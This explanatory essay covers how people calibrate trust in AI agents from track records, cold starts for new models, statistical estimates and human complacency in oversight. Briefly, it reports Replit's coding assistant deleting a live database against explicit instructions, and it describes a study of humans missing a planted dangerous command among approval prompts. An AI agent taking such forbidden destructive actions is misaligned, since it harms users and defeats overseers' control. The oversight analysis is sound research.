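# Trusting AI agents by their track record, and giving new and updated models a fair start

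## What a track record is, and how a newcomer gets locked out

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that let it carry out tasks such as fixing software, answering customers or processing invoices. People decide how far to rely on an agent partly by its track record, which is how it has done on earlier work. New models arrive every few weeks without a track record. If people give work only to agents that have one, a new model can never build its own, even when it would do the work better.

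Suppose an accounts office has used one agent for several months to match supplier invoices to purchase orders. Staff have checked 100 of its tasks and found 90 correct. Last week a developer released a new model that scores well on published tests, but nobody in the office has seen it handle an invoice. The manager can stay with the old agent, move all the work to the new one, or give the new one a few invoices and have someone check the results. If the manager stays with the old agent, the office can expect about ten errors in every hundred tasks. Switching might halve that number or triple it, and the manager can't tell which because the office has no data of its own on the new model.

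### Records, trust and reputation

The office's log is a track record, meaning a record of the outcomes of an agent's past tasks, what the tasks were, and who judged them. A score of 90 out of 100 is hard to interpret on its own, because the invoices may all have been simple or the agent may have marked its own work. An agent that already has a substantial record is the incumbent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever is trusted, so either can exist without the other. Most philosophers also hold that trust between people is more than reliance, because someone let down by a friend is betrayed, not just disappointed as they would be by a broken alarm clock. An office choosing software needs only a simpler notion of trust, close to what philosophers call the risk-assessment view, in which trusting someone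 means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on people who work with automated systems, such as pilots and plant operators, also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to set it up.

Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how often, and how badly, the agent fails on the task it is given. Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it is tied to particular functions of a system, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability as they happen. A manager's trust can easily lack functional specificity, as when she lets the invoice agent run the payroll because "it has been good so far", or temporal specificity, as when she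 relies on the agent as before after the developer has replaced its underlying model.

When many users pool their experience, they need a reputation system, which collects outcomes or ratings and shows a summary to future users. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. It defines trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to context, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of what a particular high-stakes job demands. The paper also notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, which is one more reason to describe the tasks in the record.

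### Three cold starts

A cold start occurs when the chooser has little or no outcome data about an agent, version or product. The term is familiar from recommender systems, which suggest films or products and have no data on an item that has just been added to the catalogue. With AI agents, it covers three situations that need different remedies.

The plainest case is a new model. *RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for routers, the software that decides which model handles each request. A router learns from past requests, the responses to them and the scores those responses received, and a new model has none of these. The conventional way to add one is to run it on a large batch of requests, score the answers and retrain the router, which is slow and expensive to repeat at every release. Agent marketplaces have the same problem. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation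 system that derives ratings from payments between buyers and providers, so a new provider has no rating until at least one buyer with a relevant payment history adopts it. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for rating agents that write, review and audit software, leaves several problems open, including cold-start mechanisms.

An updated model is a less obvious case, because it has a record, but one earned by the previous version. The invoice agent may keep its name while the model beneath it changes, and changes to its instructions, tools or permissions can also alter its behaviour. The old record is surely some evidence about the new version, but how much is hard to say in advance, and experience with replacements suggests caution. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies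 with at least 100 employees. Among respondents whose company had replaced the model inside a working application during the past year, only 13% described the swap as close to a configuration change. Companies often had to rework the application or return to the earlier model. The survey covered replacements of every sort, so the figure probably overstates the trouble that a minor update causes.

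The third case is a known model on a new kind of task. The chooser may have thousands of logged outcomes, all of them for other tasks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust usually has three parts (one party trusts another *to do* something), and competence in one area does not imply competence in another. Routers face the same problem. According to *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026), earlier work often assumed a set of labelled examples from the same field as the incoming requests, with every candidate model already scored on them. An office that moves its agent from invoices to contract review has no such set, so the incumbent is a newcomer too, and its advantage over a rival is smaller than its long record suggests.

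### From record to choice and back

Choosing an agent is a repeating loop. The chooser uses the records to estimate how reliable each agent is, then gives the task to one of them. Somebody logs whether that agent succeeded or failed, and the next choice starts from the longer record. Only the chosen agent produces a result, so the office learns nothing about how the other one would have handled the same invoice.

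Lee and See describe this loop for automation in general: people are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, and without using it they get little information that could make their trust grow. They add that the strength of the effect depends on what the system does. If a system only highlights possible targets, an operator can learn how good it is by watching it, without acting on its advice. If a system controls a pump, an operator can learn how good it is only by letting it control the pump. Most agents that carry out tasks, rather than suggest answers, are like the pump controller. The loop also magnifies small initial differences. Two operators may start with almost the same attitude, but if one uses the automation and the other takes manual control, the first may come to trust it more and the second less and less.

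The office is more likely to correct an overestimate of an agent than an underestimate. If it overrates an agent, it gives that agent more work, and the failures that follow bring the estimate down. If it underrates an agent, it gives that agent less work or none, so the low estimate tends to remain. Psychologists and organisation theorists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect persists even when a poor first impression reduces further trials without ending them. In one example, a learner tries an option with a true average payoff of zero twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average was positive and only one more if it was negative. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 because there is just one new result to offset it. If payoffs are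 normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners underestimate the option, even though they all average their results correctly. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it can persist for an agent that no longer gets work.

Lock-out is the extreme form of this. An agent gets no tasks because it has no record, or only a short and bad one, and its record cannot improve because it gets no tasks. The way out is exploration, which means giving tasks to an agent that does not look best, to learn about it.

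### Ninety successes against one failure

In the invoice office, the incumbent has 90 successes in 100 tasks. Suppose the newcomer's true success rate is 95%, though nobody in the office knows this, and it fails its first invoice. An agent with that success rate fails its first task one time in twenty.

To compare the two, the manager needs an estimate that does not drop to zero after a single failure. A common method, and a simple case of Bayesian updating, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record. An agent with *s* successes in *n* tasks then gets the estimate (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 91/102 (89%) for the incumbent and 1/3 (33%) for the newcomer.

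A manager who always picks the agent with the higher estimate now goes back to the incumbent for every later invoice. The newcomer's estimate stays at 1/3 because it gets no more tasks. The incumbent would have to fail its next 172 tasks in a row before its estimate fell below that, so in practice the newcomer never gets another chance. If the incumbent's true success rate is 90%, it will make about 100 errors in the next 1,000 invoices, where the newcomer would have made about 50.

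The newcomer would have been locked out even without its unlucky start. Before its first task its estimate was 1/2, far below 89%, so a manager who followed the rule strictly would not have tried it, and somebody must have made an exception. Success on that invoice would have raised its estimate only to 2/3. It would have needed eight straight successes from the start to overtake the incumbent, and after the initial failure it needs sixteen. The rule goes wrong because it compares the two estimates without considering how much evidence supports each. The 89% is based on a hundred tasks and is unlikely to be far off, while the 1/3 is based on one task and is compatible with almost any true rate.

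Theorists have long used a starker version of this example, recounted in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026). A chooser tries two options once each, and the better one happens to fail while the worse one succeeds. A chooser who always takes the option with the higher average then stays with the worse one permanently. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier customers' results, pick one of two products and add their own result to the history. Even when the history begins with many trials of each product, there is a substantial probability that all but a few customers choose the worse one. Pessimistic customers do no better. A small share of optimists, who give a little-tried product the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduces the losses.

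The 2026 paper extends the model to people who make several attempts in one sitting, as users of an AI system do when they try a few ways of getting a document written. These users have their own reason to experiment, since they can use what they learn from the first attempt in the second. But for any fixed number of attempts per user, there is still a nonzero chance that the better option drops out of use, and the expected loss compared with always choosing it grows in proportion to time. The model assumes that everyone sees the full history and that results on one option carry no information about the other.

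Lock-out is therefore a typical danger of choosing this way, but it isn't certain. If results never varied, and each user could try both options and keep the better outcome, the first user would show everyone else which option was better. Banihashem and colleagues also cite conditions under which pure exploitation works well, such as when tasks vary so much that different options look best at different times. A newcomer may therefore get a chance in an office with a broad mix of work, even if nobody plans it.

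### Two opposite errors

The manager can make the mistake of shutting out a better agent, but can also trust an unproven one too much, for example by moving all the invoices to the new model because of its published scores and discovering later that it pays duplicates. In research on automation, Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on a system beyond its capabilities, and disuse when they reject capabilities it has. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

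A grounded ship is easier to notice than disuse because it leads to an inquiry. In the invoice office, disuse would look like an ordinary month in which the incumbent got nine tasks in ten right. An organisation that learns only from its visible failures will tend to correct misplaced trust and overlook disuse. Turning a newcomer away is not always a mistake, though. If the new model's true success rate were 70%, the incumbent's long record would have protected the office from a bad switch. Nobody can tell from a single failed invoice whether the newcomer is better or worse than the incumbent.

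Frequent releases make both errors more common because they leave less time to build a record before the next choice. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology report whose title begins "a new flagship every six days on average", counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, or one every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Ten large Chinese developers added at least 28 more. Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4.8 in late May to 5 in July and 5.5 in September. Google also released four versions of its fast, low-cost model in under four months, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). An office that needs two months to check 100 tasks will see about three new flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI before it finishes, or nine or ten if it counts the Chinese developers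 too.

Some users switch to new models almost at once. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that sells hosting and AI tools to software developers. In that data, a model has a half-life of six weeks, and most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. These figures suggest that newcomers aren't locked out everywhere. They also suggest the opposite risk, because few teams can have gathered much of a record on a model that young. Switching looks slower in Marshall's survey, where 47% of respondents said their company had replaced a production model in the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Both sets of figures can be right, because Vercel's data measure traffic, which gives more weight to a few heavy users who switch quickly, while the survey weights respondents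 equally and asks only about applications already in service. In those applications, the extra engineering needed to switch favors the incumbent, as does its record.

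## How much a track record proves

The office's 89% estimate for its incumbent is the average of a range of success rates that could have produced 90 correct invoices in 100. The narrower that range, the more the record proves, and we can calculate its width using probability theory.

### From counts to a range

Let *p* be the agent's unknown success rate. If *p* stays the same from task to task and the results don't affect one another, the probability of a particular sequence of *s* successes and *f* failures is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. The chooser also needs a prior, which is their estimate of *p* before seeing any results and their confidence in that estimate. Statisticians often write the prior as a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, because *a* and *b* then act like successes and failures already in the log. By Bayes' theorem, the updated distribution is proportional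 to the prior times the probability of the results, which is *p*ᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹. This is another Beta distribution, with *s* added to *a* and *f* added to *b*.

The mean of the new distribution is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), where *n* is the number of tasks, as Dean shows in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open textbook for actuaries. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand and gives the formula the office used. The table applies this Beta-binomial update to three records with the same raw score. The interval holds the middle 95% of the probability.

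| Successes | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 83.3% | 59% to 98% |
| 90 in 100 | 89.2% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 in 1,000 | 89.9% | 88% to 92% |

Ten times as many tasks make the interval about a third as wide, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. After nine successes in ten, the agent could still be failing two tasks in five. The newcomer that failed its only invoice gets an interval of 1% to 84%, which excludes its true rate of 95%. This is partly because, under the flat prior, a success rate of 5% is as likely as one of 95%, so a single unlucky result shifts the estimate a lot.

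### Records with no failures

Many jobs need a failure rate far below 10%, and a good agent's record in such a job may contain no failures. If the failure rate is *q*, the probability of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

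By this rule, 100 clean invoices show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, or fifty years at the office's pace of 100 checks every two months. A single failure raises that number to about 47,000. The office must also fix the number of tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as the record looks good requires a sequential test.

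Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At best, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, about two months of driving, would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

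Comparing two ordinary agents also takes a lot of work. If the incumbent's true success rate is 90% and the newcomer's is 95%, a trial with the same standards of proof needs about 340 checked tasks from each. The newcomer's tasks alone would take the office nearly seven months, and even newer models would appear in the meantime.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, calls this unrealistic because developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road. On this view, the useful question is how much the miles add to that confidence. The writer still finds strong claims hard to prove, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

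Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already calculated how much prior confidence is necessary. They started from the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For an observer with no prior opinion, *t* hours without a failure give an even chance of another *t* hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take more than 100,000 years on one machine. A strong prior shortens the test, but then nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the program has an even chance of lasting a million, but the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

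A developer's history doesn't provide enough evidence either. If all eight of a developer's earlier products met some demanding standard, the office's formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar programs are.

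### Blending a record with the class average

Insurers have long dealt with short records, since a new policyholder has few claims or none. Their solution, credibility weighting, blends the policyholder's own record with the average for similar policyholders. Applied to agents, it is

estimate = *Z* × (own success rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (class average), with *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

The constant *k* is the average variance of a single result for one agent, divided by the variance of true success rates across agents. It is large when results are noisy or the agents in the class are similar, and a larger *k* means the class average deserves more weight. *Credibility*, a study text for actuaries, illustrates this with a die drawn at random from 60 four-sided, 30 six-sided and 10 eight-sided dice. Here *k* is 4.778, so a prediction of that die's next roll gives 17% of the weight to one earlier roll,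 or 39% to the average of three.

Suppose that invoice agents as a class succeed 85% of the time, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between agents is then 0.05², or 0.0025, and the average variance of a single result is 0.125, so *k* is 50. The incumbent's 100 tasks give it a *Z* of two-thirds and an estimate of 88.3%. The newcomer's one failure has a *Z* of only 1/51, so its estimate falls from 85% to 83.3%, compared with 33% under the flat prior. The Beta-binomial update gives the same estimates with a prior equivalent to 42.5 successes and 7.5 failures, since, as Dean shows, the two methods are identical for success-or-failure data.

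The blend narrows the gap between the two agents from 56 percentage points to 5, but it doesn't end lock-out, because a manager who always picks the agent with the higher estimate still picks the incumbent. The newcomer would now need 22 straight successes to overtake it, up from 16, because a strong prior reduces the effect of good results as well as bad ones. The estimates also depend on how varied the class is. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, *k* would be about 318, and even the incumbent's 100 tasks would get less than a quarter of the weight.

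### What breaks the calculation

These formulas assume that past tasks are a fair sample of future ones and that each was judged correctly. Agents' logs often don't meet these assumptions. A longer log doesn't fix this, because extra tasks reduce random error but not systematic error.

**Easier tasks.** Suppose the incumbent agent got 78 of 80 simple invoices right, but only 12 of 20 with missing order numbers. If a new supplier raises the share of invoices with missing order numbers to 60%, the agent's expected success rate drops from 90% to 75%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The office also knows less about these harder invoices than the full record of 100 suggests, because 12 right out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 78%.

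A useful log therefore describes each task well enough for someone to sort it later. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring agents on long tasks, classifies tasks by field and by how long a person would need, and also estimates how many tool calls a correct solution takes. It keeps human time and tool calls separate because a pilot study found that they can differ widely from one field to another.

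The length of a job matters because errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99% of single steps right, but can't recover from a mistake, will complete only about 60% of fifty-step jobs. An agent that can recover will do much better. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines how recovery affects testing on dangerous tasks, where the tester hopes the agent will fail, and how many failed attempts would certify that it is unlikely to complete a whole chain of steps. An agent that returns to the start after each error needs one unbroken run, while an agent that keeps its progress loses only the failed attempt. The office can't tell from a record of single steps which kind of agent it has.

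**Unreported failures.** If staff notice only half of the incumbent's errors, it made about twenty rather than the ten in the log, and its true success rate is nearer 80%. Many car crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, out of an estimated total of 382. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any study with no recorded harms how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. A log that relies on user complaints has the same weakness.

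**Weak judges.** Unlike a car, an agent may avoid the fifty-year wait because it can process 30,000 simulated invoices quickly and cheaply. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, accepts that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but questions whether the simulation and the program that judges failures can be trusted. If that program passes every duplicate payment, the agent's record will show none of these errors, however long the test runs.

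**Correlated outcomes.** Suppose 1,000 logged invoices came in ten batches of 100 near-identical ones, and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means the whole batch succeeds or fails together. The standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, leaving the equivalent of about 92 independent tasks. Logs pooled from many offices have the same problem if all the offices use one model, because every copy is likely to fail on the same odd invoice. Programs written by separate teams have far less in common than copies of one model, but in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 1993, even those programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

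A success rate also doesn't show whether failures are repeatable. One agent may have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine kinds of invoice and always fails on the tenth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by running each task several times and averaging (2*r* − 1)², where *r* is the success rate on that task. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The second is easier to use safely, because the office can send the tenth kind of invoice to a person.

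**Rare severe failures.** Imagine one agent gets 90% of invoices right and each error costs $20 to fix, an average of $2 per task. Another gets 99% right but sends $50,000 to the wrong account once in every thousand tasks, an average of $50 per task. A trial of 100 invoices has a 90% chance of missing that failure, which would make the second agent look better.

Rabanser and colleagues cite real cases of this sort, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Their own safety score multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four minor violations in a hundred. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat preventing any decline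 in it as a separate constraint. A log should also record severe failures in their own column.

### Decay and shrinkage in Cairn

Cairn is a public rating platform for agents and for the tools and data sources they use. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes its scoring rule, which starts from a Beta distribution with *a* and *b* equal to 1. After each use, a rater submits a rating between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless), and a rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. Raters can give a rating less weight if they inspected something without using it.

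Cairn then makes two adjustments. With time decay, the evidence from past ratings loses half its weight every three days, so old high ratings soon count for little if a service has got worse. With shrinkage, the published score moves towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If the remaining evidence is worth *m* ratings, Cairn gives the mean a weight of *m*/(*m* + 3) and gives the rest to 0.5. This is the actuaries' formula with *k* set to 3 and 0.5 in place of a class average. One rating of 0 for a brand-new agent produces a mean of 1/3, a weight of 1/4 and a published score of 0.458, so a bad first report harms a newcomer far less than it did in the invoice office.

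A three-day half-life discards a lot of evidence, though. At 100 checks every two months, the office's log would never count for more than seven or eight recent tasks, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% would score about 0.72. After a month without ratings, its score would return to almost exactly 0.5. An agent would need nearly 7,000 ratings a day to maintain evidence equivalent to 30,000 recent tasks. Rapid decay suits a web service that may break overnight, but it makes rare failures impossible to rule out. It also depends only on the time elapsed, so an agent updated this morning keeps yesterday's score.

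Chard and colleagues tested the rule in simulations in which agents chose one another, saw whether the answer was right and left a rating. For agents that made mistakes at a fixed rate, the final scores differed from true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. The simulated honest raters never misjudged an answer, so real scores will be less accurate. Pooled ratings also failed abruptly once honest raters were no longer the majority.

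How well the ratings identified bad agents depended heavily on how the simulated agents chose partners. Some agents always answered wrongly, and Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identified them using F1, which is 1 when there are no missed culprits or false accusations and falls with either. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners that scored at least 0.5 with a minimum level of confidence, because low-rated agents got no more work and so received no further ratings to confirm that they were bad. Lock-out therefore weakens the evidence against bad agents as well as the evidence for good ones. Cairn's own recommendations also leave out anything with little evidence behind it, including every unrated agent.

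Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03). A second model's ratings correlated well with the first's (0.85), but the two differed most on middling comments. Chard and colleagues conclude that upvotes measure popularity and are almost useless for judging trustworthiness. That may be right, but both models used the same scoring guide, so their agreement doesn't show that the guide measures trustworthiness.

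Bad records were also harder to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn by describing a task, the tool or data source the rater had used appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. So finding no warnings about a tool or data source doesn't mean it's safe.

### What a record supports at different stakes

For low-stakes work, such as drafting emails that someone will read before sending, a short record is enough. Thirty tasks without a failure put the failure rate below about 10%, and if that estimate is wrong, someone spends a few more minutes editing. An office can reasonably give such work to a newcomer with almost no record, since the newcomer will soon build one by doing the work.

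Medium-stakes errors waste money or time, but someone can still correct them, as when an agent posts invoices that accountants reconcile every month. About 300 tasks with no known failures support the claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, if those tasks resemble the coming work and someone has actively searched a sample of them for errors. An incumbent's long record is most valuable at this level, because a newcomer needs months to match it and the office can check whether the record covers the right tasks.

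Where one error could empty an account or injure a patient, an acceptable failure rate may be 1 in 10,000 or much lower, and a track record of ordinary length can't show that an agent meets it. This applies to established models as well as new ones. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on the software being that reliable. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that ruled out assuming a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good its record. Systems that need a lower rate therefore need separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

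The office could do the same with a second check on large payments. If the agent makes a dangerous payment once in 100 tasks and the check misses one in 100 of those, a dangerous payment gets through in only 1 in 10,000 tasks. A few hundred tests of each part could support both figures. The multiplication holds only if the agent and the check fail independently. A second copy of the same model would be a poor checker because it would tend to miss the payments the first copy got wrong.

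## How people turn experience with an agent into trust

People who work with an agent watch it do the job and check it less after enough good results. Few calculate how much its record proves. The best evidence of this comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because these products log each approval and interruption.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, unless they turned on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops), and more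 experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That suggests users had good reason to give the agent at least some of the extra freedom. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less enthusiastic about the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

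The rise could also have causes other than earned trust. Some users may simply have changed a default setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave the satisfied users. Anthropic acknowledges that users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder, rather than because they are watching more closely. The company also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, so an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake.

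The data cover one company's product over a few months, and nearly all the Claude Code sessions involved software, which is easier to test than a legal opinion or a diagnosis. The data measure how much freedom users gave the agent but don't show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

### A planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips those prompts altogether. A high approval rate isn't careless in itself, since most commands are safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. Reviewing a plan lets them weigh in on how to do the work, while a permission prompt usually covers one more routine command in the middle of it.

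A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It was testing its own product, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully.

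The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers missed the command, so a long run of safe prompts can't explain most of the failure.

### How good results spoil the record

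Psychologists have studied this loss of attention for decades, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises two lines of that work. People watching for signals miss more of them as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer. Operators of automated systems also check less as the failure rate falls, which researchers call automation complacency. Checking less is partly sensible, because checks take time and most find nothing when the system is good. A user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

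But the record depends on those same checks. Suppose the invoice office's incumbent has a true success rate of 90% throughout. Staff catch all ten errors in the first 100 invoices, five of the ten in the next 100, and two of the ten in the 100 after that. The log shows 90%, then 95%, then 98%, although the agent hasn't improved, and the rising figures give staff a reason to check even less. The office then tries a newcomer with a true success rate of 95%. Staff watch it closely because it is new, so they catch all five errors in its first 100 invoices and log 95%, which looks worse than the incumbent's latest 98%. Complacency can therefore keep out a better agent even when the office gives it a fair number of tasks.

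Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people miss errors that nothing flags. In their experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that passed the checks, in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A log based on their judgment would have recorded most of those failures as successes.

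Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. This is weak evidence against the idea that long use of an agent teaches people when to step in, though 36 participants are too few to settle the question.

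A visible failure may restore people's attention only until the agent's next correct result. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. These counts come from twelve and six people, respectively. Across all tasks, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

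Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reviewing a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped reviewers find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make their final decisions meaningfully more accurate.

### How far a success or failure moves people

Earlier research found that people often stop using a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than a human adviser. This pattern is called algorithm aversion. Other studies found people who preferred algorithms to human judgment. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) review both findings in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and note that much of the evidence comes from conventional tools, which may not resemble today's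 generative AI.

In the researchers' own experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail once, three times or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one failure and five, that value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain some of the gap. Errors on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment included no human adviser, so it can't show whether people still judge AI more harshly than they judge each other.

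In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) also found that people responded weakly to an assistant's results. They gave 240 people three tasks of ten trials each with a simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each trial, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

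A manager who updates half as much as the evidence warrants would put a good newcomer to the invoice office at a disadvantage. Under the flat prior, ten straight successes should raise the newcomer's estimated success rate from 50% to 92%, above the incumbent's 89%, but this manager's estimate would reach only 71%. An early failure would lower it to 42% instead of 33%. These estimates affect who gets the work, because participants who thought the assistant was more accurate were much more likely to let it answer for them.

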